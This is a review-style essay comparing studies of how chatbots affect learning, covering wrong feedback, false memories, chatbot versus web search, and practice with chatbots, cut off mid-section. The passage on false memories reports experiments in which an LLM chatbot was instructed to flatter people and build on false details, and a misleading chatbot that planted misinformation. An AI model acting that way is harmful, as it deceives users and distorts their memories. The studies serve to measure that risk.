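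The published abstract mentions no difference in gains between always-right and always-wrong feedback, but the experiment could easily have missed one, so it doesn't show that wrong feedback works as well as right feedback. The experiment had 252 people in four groups, or about 63 per group if the groups were equal in size. With groups that small, a real difference of 0.2 SD between two of them would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

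The abstract also contradicts itself about how useful people found the feedback. It first states that the always-wrong group rated the feedback as more useful than the other two groups did, but later states that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The abstract therefore doesn't settle whether learners appreciate bad feedback.

The results on perceived accuracy are clearer. The more errors people received, the less accurate they thought the feedback was, and those who began with more knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. But prior knowledge did not significantly change the effect of errors on learning gains, whereas in Li's study the people who knew the least lost the most.

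### How both results can hold

Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones, while the striking result from Steinbach and colleagues compares wrong feedback with none. Suppose a class scores 40 before a lesson, and afterwards 60 with right feedback, 50 with wrong feedback and 42 with no feedback. The score with wrong feedback is 10 points lower than with right feedback but 8 points higher than with none, so one paper could correctly report harm and another a benefit.

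Steinbach and colleagues suggest that false feedback may have helped because people noticed the mistakes, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the maths. They measured the lower accuracy ratings and the extra time, but the link from these to the gain is their interpretation. The extra time could also be a symptom of the confusion that the always-wrong group reported. One test would be to give some of that group a time limit. If their gain vanished, the extra time probably mattered.

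Research on worked examples makes the interpretation more plausible. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites studies in which students understood a concept more deeply after correcting wrong solutions than after studying only right ones. The benefit depends on students working out what is wrong, which they don't do if they think the solution is right.

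Noticing that something is wrong may not be enough either. One beginner in Rahe and Maalej's programming experiment had an error message they couldn't understand. The chatbot claimed the error was gone, and nothing in the conversation explained what the mistake had been.

How obvious an error is probably matters a great deal. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2025 paper on feedback in statistics courses, cites earlier research in which feedback that approved a wrong answer was particularly harmful because students found this kind of error harder to detect. A student whose wrong answer is approved has less reason to go over it again than one whose correct answer is marked wrong.

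The way a chatbot presents an error also affects whether people detect it. In a later experiment, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter answers helped people catch errors that contained logical fallacies. Nobody has tested, with the same learners and the same task, whether the errors in the Steinbach experiment were easier to spot than those in Li's lesson.

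People may also learn to distrust an adviser that is always wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that LLMs could persuade people of false answers to questions about scientific reasoning. When people had outside feedback, however, they relied more on an adviser that had been helpful before than on one that hadn't. The study did not test whether an adviser's poor record improves learning. Distrust of consistently wrong advice might explain why feedback that was wrong half the time did no better than no feedback, because learners can't simply reject advice that is often right.

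The tasks differed too. In Li's lesson, people could ask for a fact and then use it in a problem. In a tutoring system, feedback follows the learner's own attempt, so learners can compare the two, and they can often redo the calculation. Neither team tested its own errors in the other's task.

Finally, Li's low scores come from problems that people solved with a faulty chatbot available, while Steinbach's gains come from a test at the end of each lesson. A learner might do badly in practice and recover by the test. This can't fully explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also found harm to learning outcomes.

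Li's result is more relevant to students using ordinary chatbots. Most chatbots are right far more than half the time on common course material, so students rarely develop the suspicion that seems to have helped the always-wrong group.

### Whether a false answer stays in memory

Steinbach and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research. The closest experiment that included a delay concerns eyewitnesses. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of a shop robbery. Some of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned the place where the robbers left their car, although they had arrived on foot.

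People answered these questions in an online form or in a chat with either a scripted chatbot or one running on an LLM. The researchers had told the LLM to agree with people's answers and build on them. If someone agreed that there was a car, the chatbot praised them and added that the camera had probably filmed it. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as true.

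| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the LLM chatbot hadn't faded after a week. But the control group made more mistakes as its memory of the video weakened, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 points to 16. People who had talked to the LLM chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was, though the two groups didn't differ in their confidence in true memories.

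A student asking about osmosis might be easier to mislead than the witnesses, who had seen the robbery for themselves, because the student usually has no firsthand knowledge of the answer. On the other hand, the researchers had told the chatbot to flatter people and elaborate on their mistakes, so the closest case in studying is a student whose wrong guess the chatbot agrees with.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, came closer to coursework by using a written article. After reading it, 180 people either did nothing more, read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This suggests that conversation itself fixes a false statement in memory better than reading does. However, the experiment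 tested only immediate recall, as noted in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Participants also had only one article, whereas a student might meet the same fact in a lecture, a textbook and a seminar.

Suppose Mara believes the chatbot's claim that red blood cells burst because they pump in water, and her lecturer later corrects her. Psychologists have studied such corrections for decades, mostly with invented news events and without chatbots. They usually find that a false statement goes on affecting people's reasoning after someone has corrected it, which they call the continued-influence effect. In a well-known experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read messages about a warehouse fire, including a false clue to its cause that a later message corrected. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*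 notes that the effect can occur even in people who remember the correction.

Wrong answers usually have a modest effect on learning. *You don't have to tell a story!* found that misinformation still had a small but reliable influence on people's reasoning after it was corrected. Corrections worked less well after a delay, when people's average score for remembering what they had read had fallen from 81% to 62%.

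Mara's lecturer is more likely to correct her mistake by explaining the true cause. Research reviewed in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) indicates that people need another explanation to replace the false one. If the lecturer says only that cells don't pump in water, Mara still won't know why they burst. Learning that water moves by itself towards the saltier side gives her an explanation to use instead. The same review describes how repetition can make a statement seem truer, even to people who know the subject well, so checking an answer by asking the chatbot again may also make an error more convincing.

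A corrected error may still return over time. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, people relied more on false explanations after a week, including people who had never read them in the experiment. The researchers suspect that as people forgot the details, they fell back on whatever sounded plausible. A chatbot's errors usually sound plausible too. The corrections had also become less effective by then, but they didn't backfire by making people rely more on the false explanation.

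## Learning from chatbot answers compared with web search

There is some evidence that students remember less from a chatbot's answer than from web search, and some that they remember more. Suppose Mara asks a chatbot why red blood cells burst in pure water, and this time the answer is right. She may remember less of it than if she had pieced the explanation together from three web pages. Or she may remember more, because the chatbot explained osmosis more clearly than the pages did and left her time to ask about kidneys.

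### The steps of a web search

Researchers in the field of search as learning study what people learn while they look things up. *The Search as Learning Spaceship* (von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of the psychology and technology involved.

To learn about red blood cells through a web search, Mara has to write a query, choose among the results, read and compare some pages, and combine what she has read into an explanation. With a chatbot, she still has to write a question, but she can be vague at first and clarify later, and she reads only one text. The chatbot chooses the sources, if it uses any, and combines the information into an answer.

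In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) argue that people gain deep knowledge by finding and combining sources, so those who skip these steps should know a topic less well. Many teachers would agree. In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?*, Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) asked 75 educators which steps students should do for themselves. The educators objected least to automating the collection of material, and thought it more important that students word their own questions and select and organise the material themselves. When asked for the best source for a student studying alone, 39 chose books, 27 Google and 9 ChatGPT. These answers are opinions, and 28 of the 75 educators had never used ChatGPT.

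Research on web search only partly supports these teachers. Yang, Shin and colleagues cite studies in which people who spent more time reading pages, rather than searching, learned more. A chatbot removes most of the searching, so this finding could count in its favour if students read as much as before. *Search+Chat* (Yang, Urgo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people learned more from plain text than from web pages with advertisements and other distractions. But in another experiment it cites, people learned most when they took notes and used an ordinary search page instead of a text chat.

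Some of the work in a web search, such as closing cookie banners and opening irrelevant pages, surely doesn't help students learn. A chatbot saves them this work, but also the work of comparing and combining sources, which may help them learn. Its overall effect on learning is therefore hard to predict.

### Advice for a friend

Melumad and Yun, of the University of Pennsylvania, tested their theory in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people recruited through Prolific imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about this from either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice.

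Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more similar from person to person.

Google and ChatGPT may have given people different information, so the second experiment, with 1,979 people, kept the facts the same. Everyone could type one query, but the researchers had prepared the results in advance. Some people saw a series of linked websites, and others saw the same facts in a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary still led to shallower knowledge, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

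In the third experiment, everyone used Google to learn how to lead a healthier life. Some got ordinary search results and others got Google's AI Overview, a summary that Google's software generates for a query. The difference appeared again, which suggests that it didn't depend on people's habits or expectations about ChatGPT.

According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found advice based on AI answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

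Adding links didn't solve the problem. In an experiment with about 800 people, Melumad and Yun used a version of ChatGPT that provided live links to its sources, but only about one in four people opened any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. If three-quarters of people ignore the links, even a large benefit to the rest will raise the average only a little.

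The experiments are large and well controlled, but they did not test people's knowledge, for example by asking when to plant tomatoes. The researchers judged depth of learning from participants' own reports, readers' ratings of their advice and computer analysis of it. Someone who writes only three lines of advice may know little, or may know more and not care to write it down. The second is quite plausible, because people felt little ownership of their advice.

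With 1,979 people in two groups, researchers can reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, so a statistically significant result may be small.

Most participants were adults paid a fee that didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so they had less reason to keep reading than a student preparing for an exam. Hedrih notes that later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants personally, which partly answers this objection. The topics were also everyday ones, where original advice is valuable, whereas it is a good result if biology students all give the same correct account of osmosis.

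In an earlier study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), 91 students researched a scientific question with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users found the work less mentally demanding, but their reasoning was shallower. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, but the result matches Melumad and Yun's, and the task was closer to coursework than gardening is.

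### What students know afterwards

Three other experiments tested students' knowledge directly, and none clearly showed that chatbot users ended up knowing less than people who had searched the web.

After surveying educators, Yang, Shin and colleagues had 92 university students in South Korea study one unfamiliar subject on each of three days: the solar system, statistical sampling and databases. Each student used a textbook on one day, Google on another and ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, on the third. They studied for 40 minutes, drew a map of the concepts they had learned and answered nine multiple-choice questions. Two weeks later they answered the same questions in a different order.

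The maps that students drew after using ChatGPT had more concepts than those drawn after using the textbook (an average of 23.8 against 18.7) and more connections between them. On the immediate test, students did equally well with ChatGPT and Google, and worse with the textbook. The textbook was at a disadvantage because the researchers had turned off keyword search to imitate a paper book, and students had only 40 minutes to find their way around an unfamiliar subject.

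Yang, Shin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's lead over the textbook had shrunk after two weeks, but it apparently remained significant when they combined the three subjects. Their conclusion that ChatGPT was less effective than books for long-term retention refers to the larger drop in scores. A student who scores 8 out of 9 today and 6 in two weeks has forgotten more than one who scores 5 both times, but she still knows more, which is what matters for passing an exam.

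The experiment also required students to do some of the work that chatbots usually make unnecessary. They had to write down each question they wanted to answer, collect useful points and enter an answer in their notes. They completed about as many notes with ChatGPT as with the other sources, except in the database session. The authors take this as evidence that chatbots don't make learners passive, but people who use a chatbot at home can skip the notes. A GPT model wrote the test questions, so they may have suited students who had just read ChatGPT's explanations.

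Students with higher grades did better whichever source they used. One reason may be how they read the answers. In videos of 15 students using ChatGPT, the eight with high grades spent more time reading answers thoroughly and returning to earlier ones, while the seven with low grades mostly skimmed and more often copied and pasted. The groups are very small, though, and good students probably differ in many other ways.

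Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, compared sources across easier and harder tasks. They randomly assigned 123 information systems students to use ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or nothing during three lab sessions on data privacy. The first task was to explain basic terms and rules, the second to advise a company and the third to evaluate a real privacy notice. Without any tools, students took a quiz after each task and a test with reworded questions three weeks after the last task. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

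| Task | When tested | No tool | Textbook | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Same session | 60.2 | 66.0 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Explaining | Weeks later | 59.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Advising | Same session | 47.7 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| Advising | Weeks later | 45.9 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Evaluating | Same session | 46.0 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
| Evaluating | Weeks later | 44.2 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 39.9 |

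The ChatGPT group's score on the explaining task fell 17 points over those weeks, more than any other group's. But it had started highest, and it ended within about two points of the Google and textbook groups, losing its early lead over the textbook group. These figures give little support for the "long-term gaps" in the paper's title.

ChatGPT and Google users scored about the same throughout. But with 38 students in one group and 29 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. It rules out a very large loss for chatbot users, but not a moderate one.

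In the evaluating task, students without any tool had the highest scores, though none of the differences was significant. The tools didn't help, perhaps because the task listed 14 legal requirements for students to check the privacy notice against, so everyone already had most of the necessary facts. Students had also attended a lecture before each lab session, so the experiment measured what each tool added to teaching.

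In the third experiment, Yang, Urgo and colleagues gave 40 American undergraduates 40 minutes to learn about osmosis and diffusion. Half used an ordinary search engine, and the other half used one with a chatbot beside the results. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. Whenever someone in this group searched for a term, the chatbot also wrote a paragraph of background and suggested related concepts.

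Everyone took an established test of 18 questions before studying, straight afterwards and a week later. To allow for what people already knew, the researchers calculated

normalized gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that someone achieves, so a rise from 50% to 75% is a gain of 0.5. The median gain straight after studying was 0.47 with the chatbot and 0.26 without it. A week later, the medians were 0.38 and 0.17.

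The gap between these medians was 0.21 both times, though the paper describes the difference as less pronounced after a week. The statistical evidence for a difference fell short of the usual threshold at first and was weaker a week later. With 20 people per group, the safest reading is that the chatbot probably didn't hurt and may have helped. The later test is also less reliable because people took it at home, where nobody could see whether they looked anything up.

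People with the chatbot clicked on a median of 5 search results and spent 13 minutes reading web pages, compared with 9.5 results and 21 minutes for the others. Two of the 20 never opened a result. If reading several web pages were the main source of learning, this group should have learned less.

### Why the experiments disagree

The student experiments measured something different from Melumad and Yun's. A multiple-choice test shows whether someone knows which way water moves, but it doesn't measure the originality of their explanation. People who read a summary might therefore learn the main facts but miss the unusual details that make advice rich.

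Study time may matter as much. In the student experiments, everyone had a fixed 40 minutes to study, so a student who got a quick answer still had most of that time left. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning. Perhaps people learn as much per minute from chatbots as from web pages but stop sooner. Researchers could test this by having everyone research vegetable gardens for 20 minutes before writing advice.

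If this explanation is right, a chatbot does little harm to students who have set aside an evening to study, but more to those who want to finish quickly. That harm still matters because many students want to finish quickly.

### Using a chatbot and a search engine together

Outside the laboratory, students can use both chatbots and search engines. For *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026), Ma, Yue and Li randomly assigned 96 vocational college students to use a chatbot, a search engine or both. The chatbot was ChatGPT running on GPT-5.3, and the search engine was Bing. The researchers made sure that Bing displayed no AI summaries, since search engines may now show them.

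In May and June 2026, the students spent up to 20 minutes on a workplace problem about after-sales rules in online shopping. The problem involved conflicting or incomplete information. They then had up to 10 minutes to work on a similar problem with the same tools. A camera-based device recorded where they looked on the screen. The researchers told all three groups to check relevant claims and revise their answers when necessary.

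| Measure | Chatbot only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for both problems (minutes) | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Trust (scale of 1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Tried to compare sources | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Copied text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Score on first problem (out of 100) | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
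| Score on second problem (out of 100) | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

The chatbot-only group was the fastest and most trusting, and it checked the least. Students with both tools scored highest. They beat the chatbot-only group by 10 points (about 1.3 SD) on the second problem and took less than three minutes longer over the two problems. They also beat the search-only group by about 5 points on that problem, in less time.

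The comparison was somewhat unfair to the chatbot-only group. These students weren't allowed to open outside web pages, so they could compare sources only by asking the chatbot for a second one. Source quality was also one of the graders' four criteria. If the criteria counted equally, it was worth 25 points, enough to account for the whole 10-point gap. The chatbot-only students may have understood the shopping rules just as well but had less to cite.

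Students kept their tools for the second problem, so the scores measure how well they performed with those tools. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured lasting ability. Students also probably checked claims more than usual because they were told to. Even so, 14 of the 32 chatbot-only students copied text directly.

Across all three groups, students who compared sources tended to score higher, even after the researchers controlled for which tools they had. Neither trust nor clicking on sources was significantly related to scores once the analysis included comparing sources and time spent looking at source information. Comparing sources may not have caused the higher scores, because more careful students may both compare sources and write better answers. It makes sense that clicking alone was not linked to higher scores, since a student can open a page without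 learning anything from it.

### Whether people follow the links

Outside experiments, people also seem reluctant to open sources. In an analysis of browsing records from 2025, the Pew Research Center found that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, about half as often as users who saw no summary. Those who saw a summary clicked on one of its cited sources in only 1% of visits.

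The figures suggest that a student must make a deliberate effort to open a source once the answer is on the screen, but they don't show that 99% of students ignore the sources for an essay. They cover users in general, many of whom wanted something like a shop's opening hours and had no reason to read further. Summaries may also appear more often for questions that a few sentences can answer, which would reduce clicking whether or not the summary satisfied anyone.

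Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on Melumad and Yun's work for Science News Explores, sees no need to give up chatbots for this reason. He thinks people who followed the links or checked the facts would get some of the benefits of a web search, but that people don't naturally use chatbots that way.

### What people do with the time they save

So far the comparison has mostly been between one chatbot answer and one web search. But if chatbots are faster, Mara can ask more questions or harder ones. She learns more in total if

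amount remembered per chatbot answer ÷ amount remembered per search > time per chatbot answer ÷ time per search.

In Ma and colleagues' study, students who used only a chatbot took 24.2 minutes, about five-sixths of the 29.1 minutes taken by those who used only web search. At that rate, Mara could get through six questions with a chatbot in the time five take with search. She would remember more in total if she remembered more than five-sixths as much from each question. If a simple question takes 30 seconds with a chatbot and three minutes with a search engine, she would need to remember only one-sixth as much from each to match the total from search.

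The argument works only if a student uses the time to study. Their maps show that students in the study by Yang, Shin and colleagues did cover more material when they had 40 minutes to fill. In the *Search+Chat* experiment, people with the chatbot asked it an average of 8.5 questions and made about 6.5 web searches each. The number of web searches didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the chatbot questions seem to have been mostly additional. Some suited a conversation, such as how temperature affected something the chatbot had just explained.

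Melumad and Yun's participants had no such period to fill, and they finished sooner. They even spent less time writing the advice, the part of the task that the chatbot hadn't done for them.

Browsing records are more encouraging. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used data on Americans' web visits from 2019 to 2024 to compare how browsing changed among people who took up chatbots at different times. New users visited more distinct websites each week, and the increase lasted. They also used search engines more, but only briefly. The number of websites should have fallen if chatbots had simply replaced reading on the web.

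The researchers also studied 226 Chrome users in greater detail from May 2025. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions involved one, and most of these sessions included a search engine as well. People visited an average of 20.8 websites in sessions with both tools, 17.1 in sessions with only a search engine and about six in sessions with only a chatbot. In about 60% of the chatbot-only sessions, more than half of the pages viewed were on a single website, compared with 32% of the same users' search-only sessions.

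Someone who starts planning a wedding or writing a dissertation may begin using a chatbot and visit more websites for the same reason, so these numbers are not evidence that chatbots make people curious. The sessions with both tools were also the longest, and the websites counted include shops and anything else people opened during them. The study required all 226 participants to have recently shopped online.

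When people switched between a search engine and a chatbot and didn't switch back, 60% of the switches were from the search engine to the chatbot. This is a little less reassuring, because a student who checks a chatbot's answer on the web would switch in the other direction. Some of the other 40% may have been checks of this kind, but the records include only which websites people visited, and nobody tested what they had learned there.

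## Using a chatbot while practising, and results on later tests

A student who practises with a chatbot can get more practice problems right but fewer exam problems right. Suppose Mara has to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. She has to work out that the given line has a slope of 2/3, remember that parallel lines have equal slopes, put the slope and the point into the equation of a line, and simplify the result to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. If she has forgotten only the rule about parallel lines, a chatbot can remind her of it and she can do the rest herself. If it gives her the final equation instead, she hands in the same correct answer without doing any of the work.

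Suppose she has ten such problems, could solve four alone, and learns from a problem only if she does most of the work. Without a chatbot, she scores 4 and learns from four problems. If the chatbot gives her a reminder on each of the other six, she scores 10 and learns from all ten. If she instead copies answers to those six, she scores 10 and learns from four, as she would have without the chatbot. If she copies all ten, she scores 10 and learns from none. Copying harms her learning only when it replaces work that would have taught her something. For real students, that work can include failed attempts, though they also learn something from reading solutions.

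### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Their study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, then students practised, and finally they took a test without books, notes or laptops. Each test problem closely resembled a practice problem. The school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period.

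Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, which had the text of the current problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to ask for the student's own work first, give the smallest hint possible and never reveal the full solution. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. For the problem about parallel lines, it was supposed to begin by asking what the student knew about the lines' slopes.

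The table shows scores out of 100, calculated by adding each chatbot's estimated effect to the average of the classes without one.

| Condition | Practice | Test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered test scores by 17%. Because test scores were low to begin with, the 17% drop was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD. The true loss could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but students who used it did no better on the test than those who had only books. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain or loss of much more than 0.1 SD.

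Students didn't notice this. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test. In the chat logs, GPT Base users most often just asked for the answer. GPT Tutor users sent more messages, spent 13% more time with the chatbot and increasingly tried to solve the problems themselves over the four sessions.

Students took the test straight after practising, so the trial measured learning over minutes. In an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. A better tutor might have produced a gain.

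### Whether wrong answers explain the loss

Bastani and colleagues measured how often GPT Base was wrong by asking it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. In 42% of cases it made a logical error (at least one wrong step), and in 8% it followed the right steps but miscalculated. The researchers didn't measure GPT Tutor's error rate, but they expected it to be low because GPT Tutor had the solutions.

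GPT Base's errors clearly hurt practice scores. On a problem that GPT Base always solved, the estimates imply a practice gain of about 36 points, slightly more than GPT Tutor's 34. So GPT Tutor's much larger overall gain in practice probably came mainly from having correct solutions rather than from its teaching.

For the test, the researchers compared losses on problems whose practice versions GPT Base had often got wrong with losses on problems it had usually got right. In points out of 100, their estimates amount to

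test points lost = 3.5 + 2.9 × logical error rate + 9.9 × arithmetic error rate.

With error rates of 0.42 and 0.08, the loss is 3.5 + 1.2 + 0.8, or 5.5 points, close to the main result. If GPT Base had never made a mistake, 3.5 points, or about two-thirds of the loss, would remain. This supports the researchers' conclusion that students did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch. But none of the three numbers is clearly different from zero on its own, although the one for arithmetic errors comes close, so the evidence about what caused the loss is weaker than the evidence that it occurred.

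The researchers also argue that many students seem to have simply copied the solutions. High-school students should notice a slip in arithmetic more easily than a flaw in reasoning, yet both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount. Students who had followed the solutions would probably have caught more of the slips.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions, so comparing the two chatbots can't separate the effects of these differences. Testing a third chatbot that had the solutions and gave them to anyone who asked would have made this possible.

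### Studying a textbook chapter or a new topic

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a few pages from an introductory economics textbook, with no worksheet to fill in. One group had only the text, a second could also use a chatbot throughout, and a third had to read for 10 minutes before the chatbot became available. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and used retrieval-augmented generation to find relevant course material. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions alone, earning 25 cents for each right answer.

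Students with a chatbot scored 0.23 SD higher on average. Those who had it throughout gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to read first gained a statistically insignificant 0.13 SD. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, that reading first would produce the larger gain. They call the difference between the two chatbot groups significant in their abstract, but it falls just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.066). The trial does not support making students read first, and it provides only weak evidence that doing so reduces learning.

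Students with free access read the book for an average of 5.7 minutes before asking the chatbot anything, and their questions became more frequent as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues suggest that free access let students clear up confusion as it arose rather than save up their questions. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Longer access didn't lead to more questions; students with free access asked 6.1 on average, and those who had to wait asked 7.0.

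These students couldn't leave early, open another website or take notes, so those who understood a paragraph sooner because of the chatbot could do little except read the next one.

In another trial, students could use a chatbot to do part of the work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in randomly chosen computer labs could use any chatbot, and most used the ChatGPT account provided (GPT-4o). The others could use the web and the library, but no AI.

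Students who had access to a chatbot while practising scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) on a test taken straight afterwards without any tools. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), though this result was borderline. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because more students in the chatbot labs broke the rules during the test. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules lowers the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating did not affect that result.

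Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs. Most users asked for explanations, but 9% only had ChatGPT do the work for them. This group's essays were rated 1.5 SD above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote an essay alone, the group's essays were rated 0.14 SD below those of the same comparison students. These results are consistent with the chatbot having replaced their effort. But the group was only about six people. They also chose to work this way, so they may have been less interested or weaker writers to begin with.

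### Programming with and without copy and paste

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) report two experiments in which German university students, nearly all of them beginners, spent 45 minutes learning the programming language Python. The course had 24 short parts, each ending in an exercise. Some students had a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which could solve every exercise. Everyone took a 20-question test before the course and a similar one afterwards, both without the chatbot, and earned one euro for each right answer on the second.

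In the first experiment, the lab's software blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers hadn't intended, so they ran a second experiment three weeks later in which copying and pasting worked. The table shows the average number of exercises solved and the improvement between the two tests.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Exercises solved | Improvement on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy and paste (107 students) | No | 15.1 | 4.8 |
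| | Yes | 16.3 | 5.4 |
| Copy and paste (69 students) | No | 14.3 | 4.2 |
| | Yes | 18.0 | 5.0 |

The chatbot had no significant effect on improvement in either experiment. This doesn't contradict the Berlin result, because a gain of 0.23 SD, or about one more right answer on the final test, would have been too small for the first experiment to detect. After adjusting for students' backgrounds, that experiment's results are compatible with anything from one fewer right answer to nearly two more.

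Copying and pasting did change how students used the chatbot. They sent an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5, almost entirely because they asked for more solutions. In 42% of these requests, they hadn't yet attempted the exercise.

The researchers then tried to separate how many topics students covered from how well they understood each one. Among students with the chatbot, those who could copy and paste solved 1.7 more exercises, but they got 1.4 fewer test questions right than others who had solved as many. The researchers conclude that having the chatbot solve exercises helps students cover more topics but understand each one less, and that the two effects cancel out. Students who asked for explanations tended to understand the topics better.

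This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying. If two students each finish 18 exercises, but one pastes in solutions to six of them, the student who worked without help is probably the faster learner and would probably have done better on the test anyway. Adjusting for scores on the first test removes only part of this difference. The researchers also allowed copying in only one of the two experiments, instead of randomly choosing which students could copy within a single experiment. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and its result is best treated as a good hypothesis.

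Lehmann and colleagues also studied homework in two programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. Students whose past answers had more closely resembled ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions. The researchers found the same pattern when they estimated the effect using ChatGPT outages, which students couldn't control. Students also did the later questions at home, so the grades are an imperfect measure of what they could do alone.

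*Help or Hype?* (Tsang, Wood and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with 49 students in a course on embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. Students had 90 minutes to prepare for a 20-minute test. In the first four tasks, two groups took turns using chatbots, and the researchers found no significant effect. In the fifth, they assigned pairs of students at random. Those with a chatbot averaged 78% and those without averaged 74%, a difference that was also not significant.

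That last difference is almost 0.3 SD, as large as the gains in Berlin and Middlebury, but 49 students are far too few to distinguish it from chance. Students could also use their own notes and silently consult their partner during the test, so their scores reflect both how well they had prepared and what they remembered. Many put little thought into their questions. In the average chat log, 41% of the questions were copied word for word from the course's instructions.

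### Homework over months and years

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China for up to 30 months. In June 2025, students reported when they had first used chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Nobody assigned chatbots at random. The researchers instead compared changes in scores:

effect = change among students who started using chatbots − change among students who never did.

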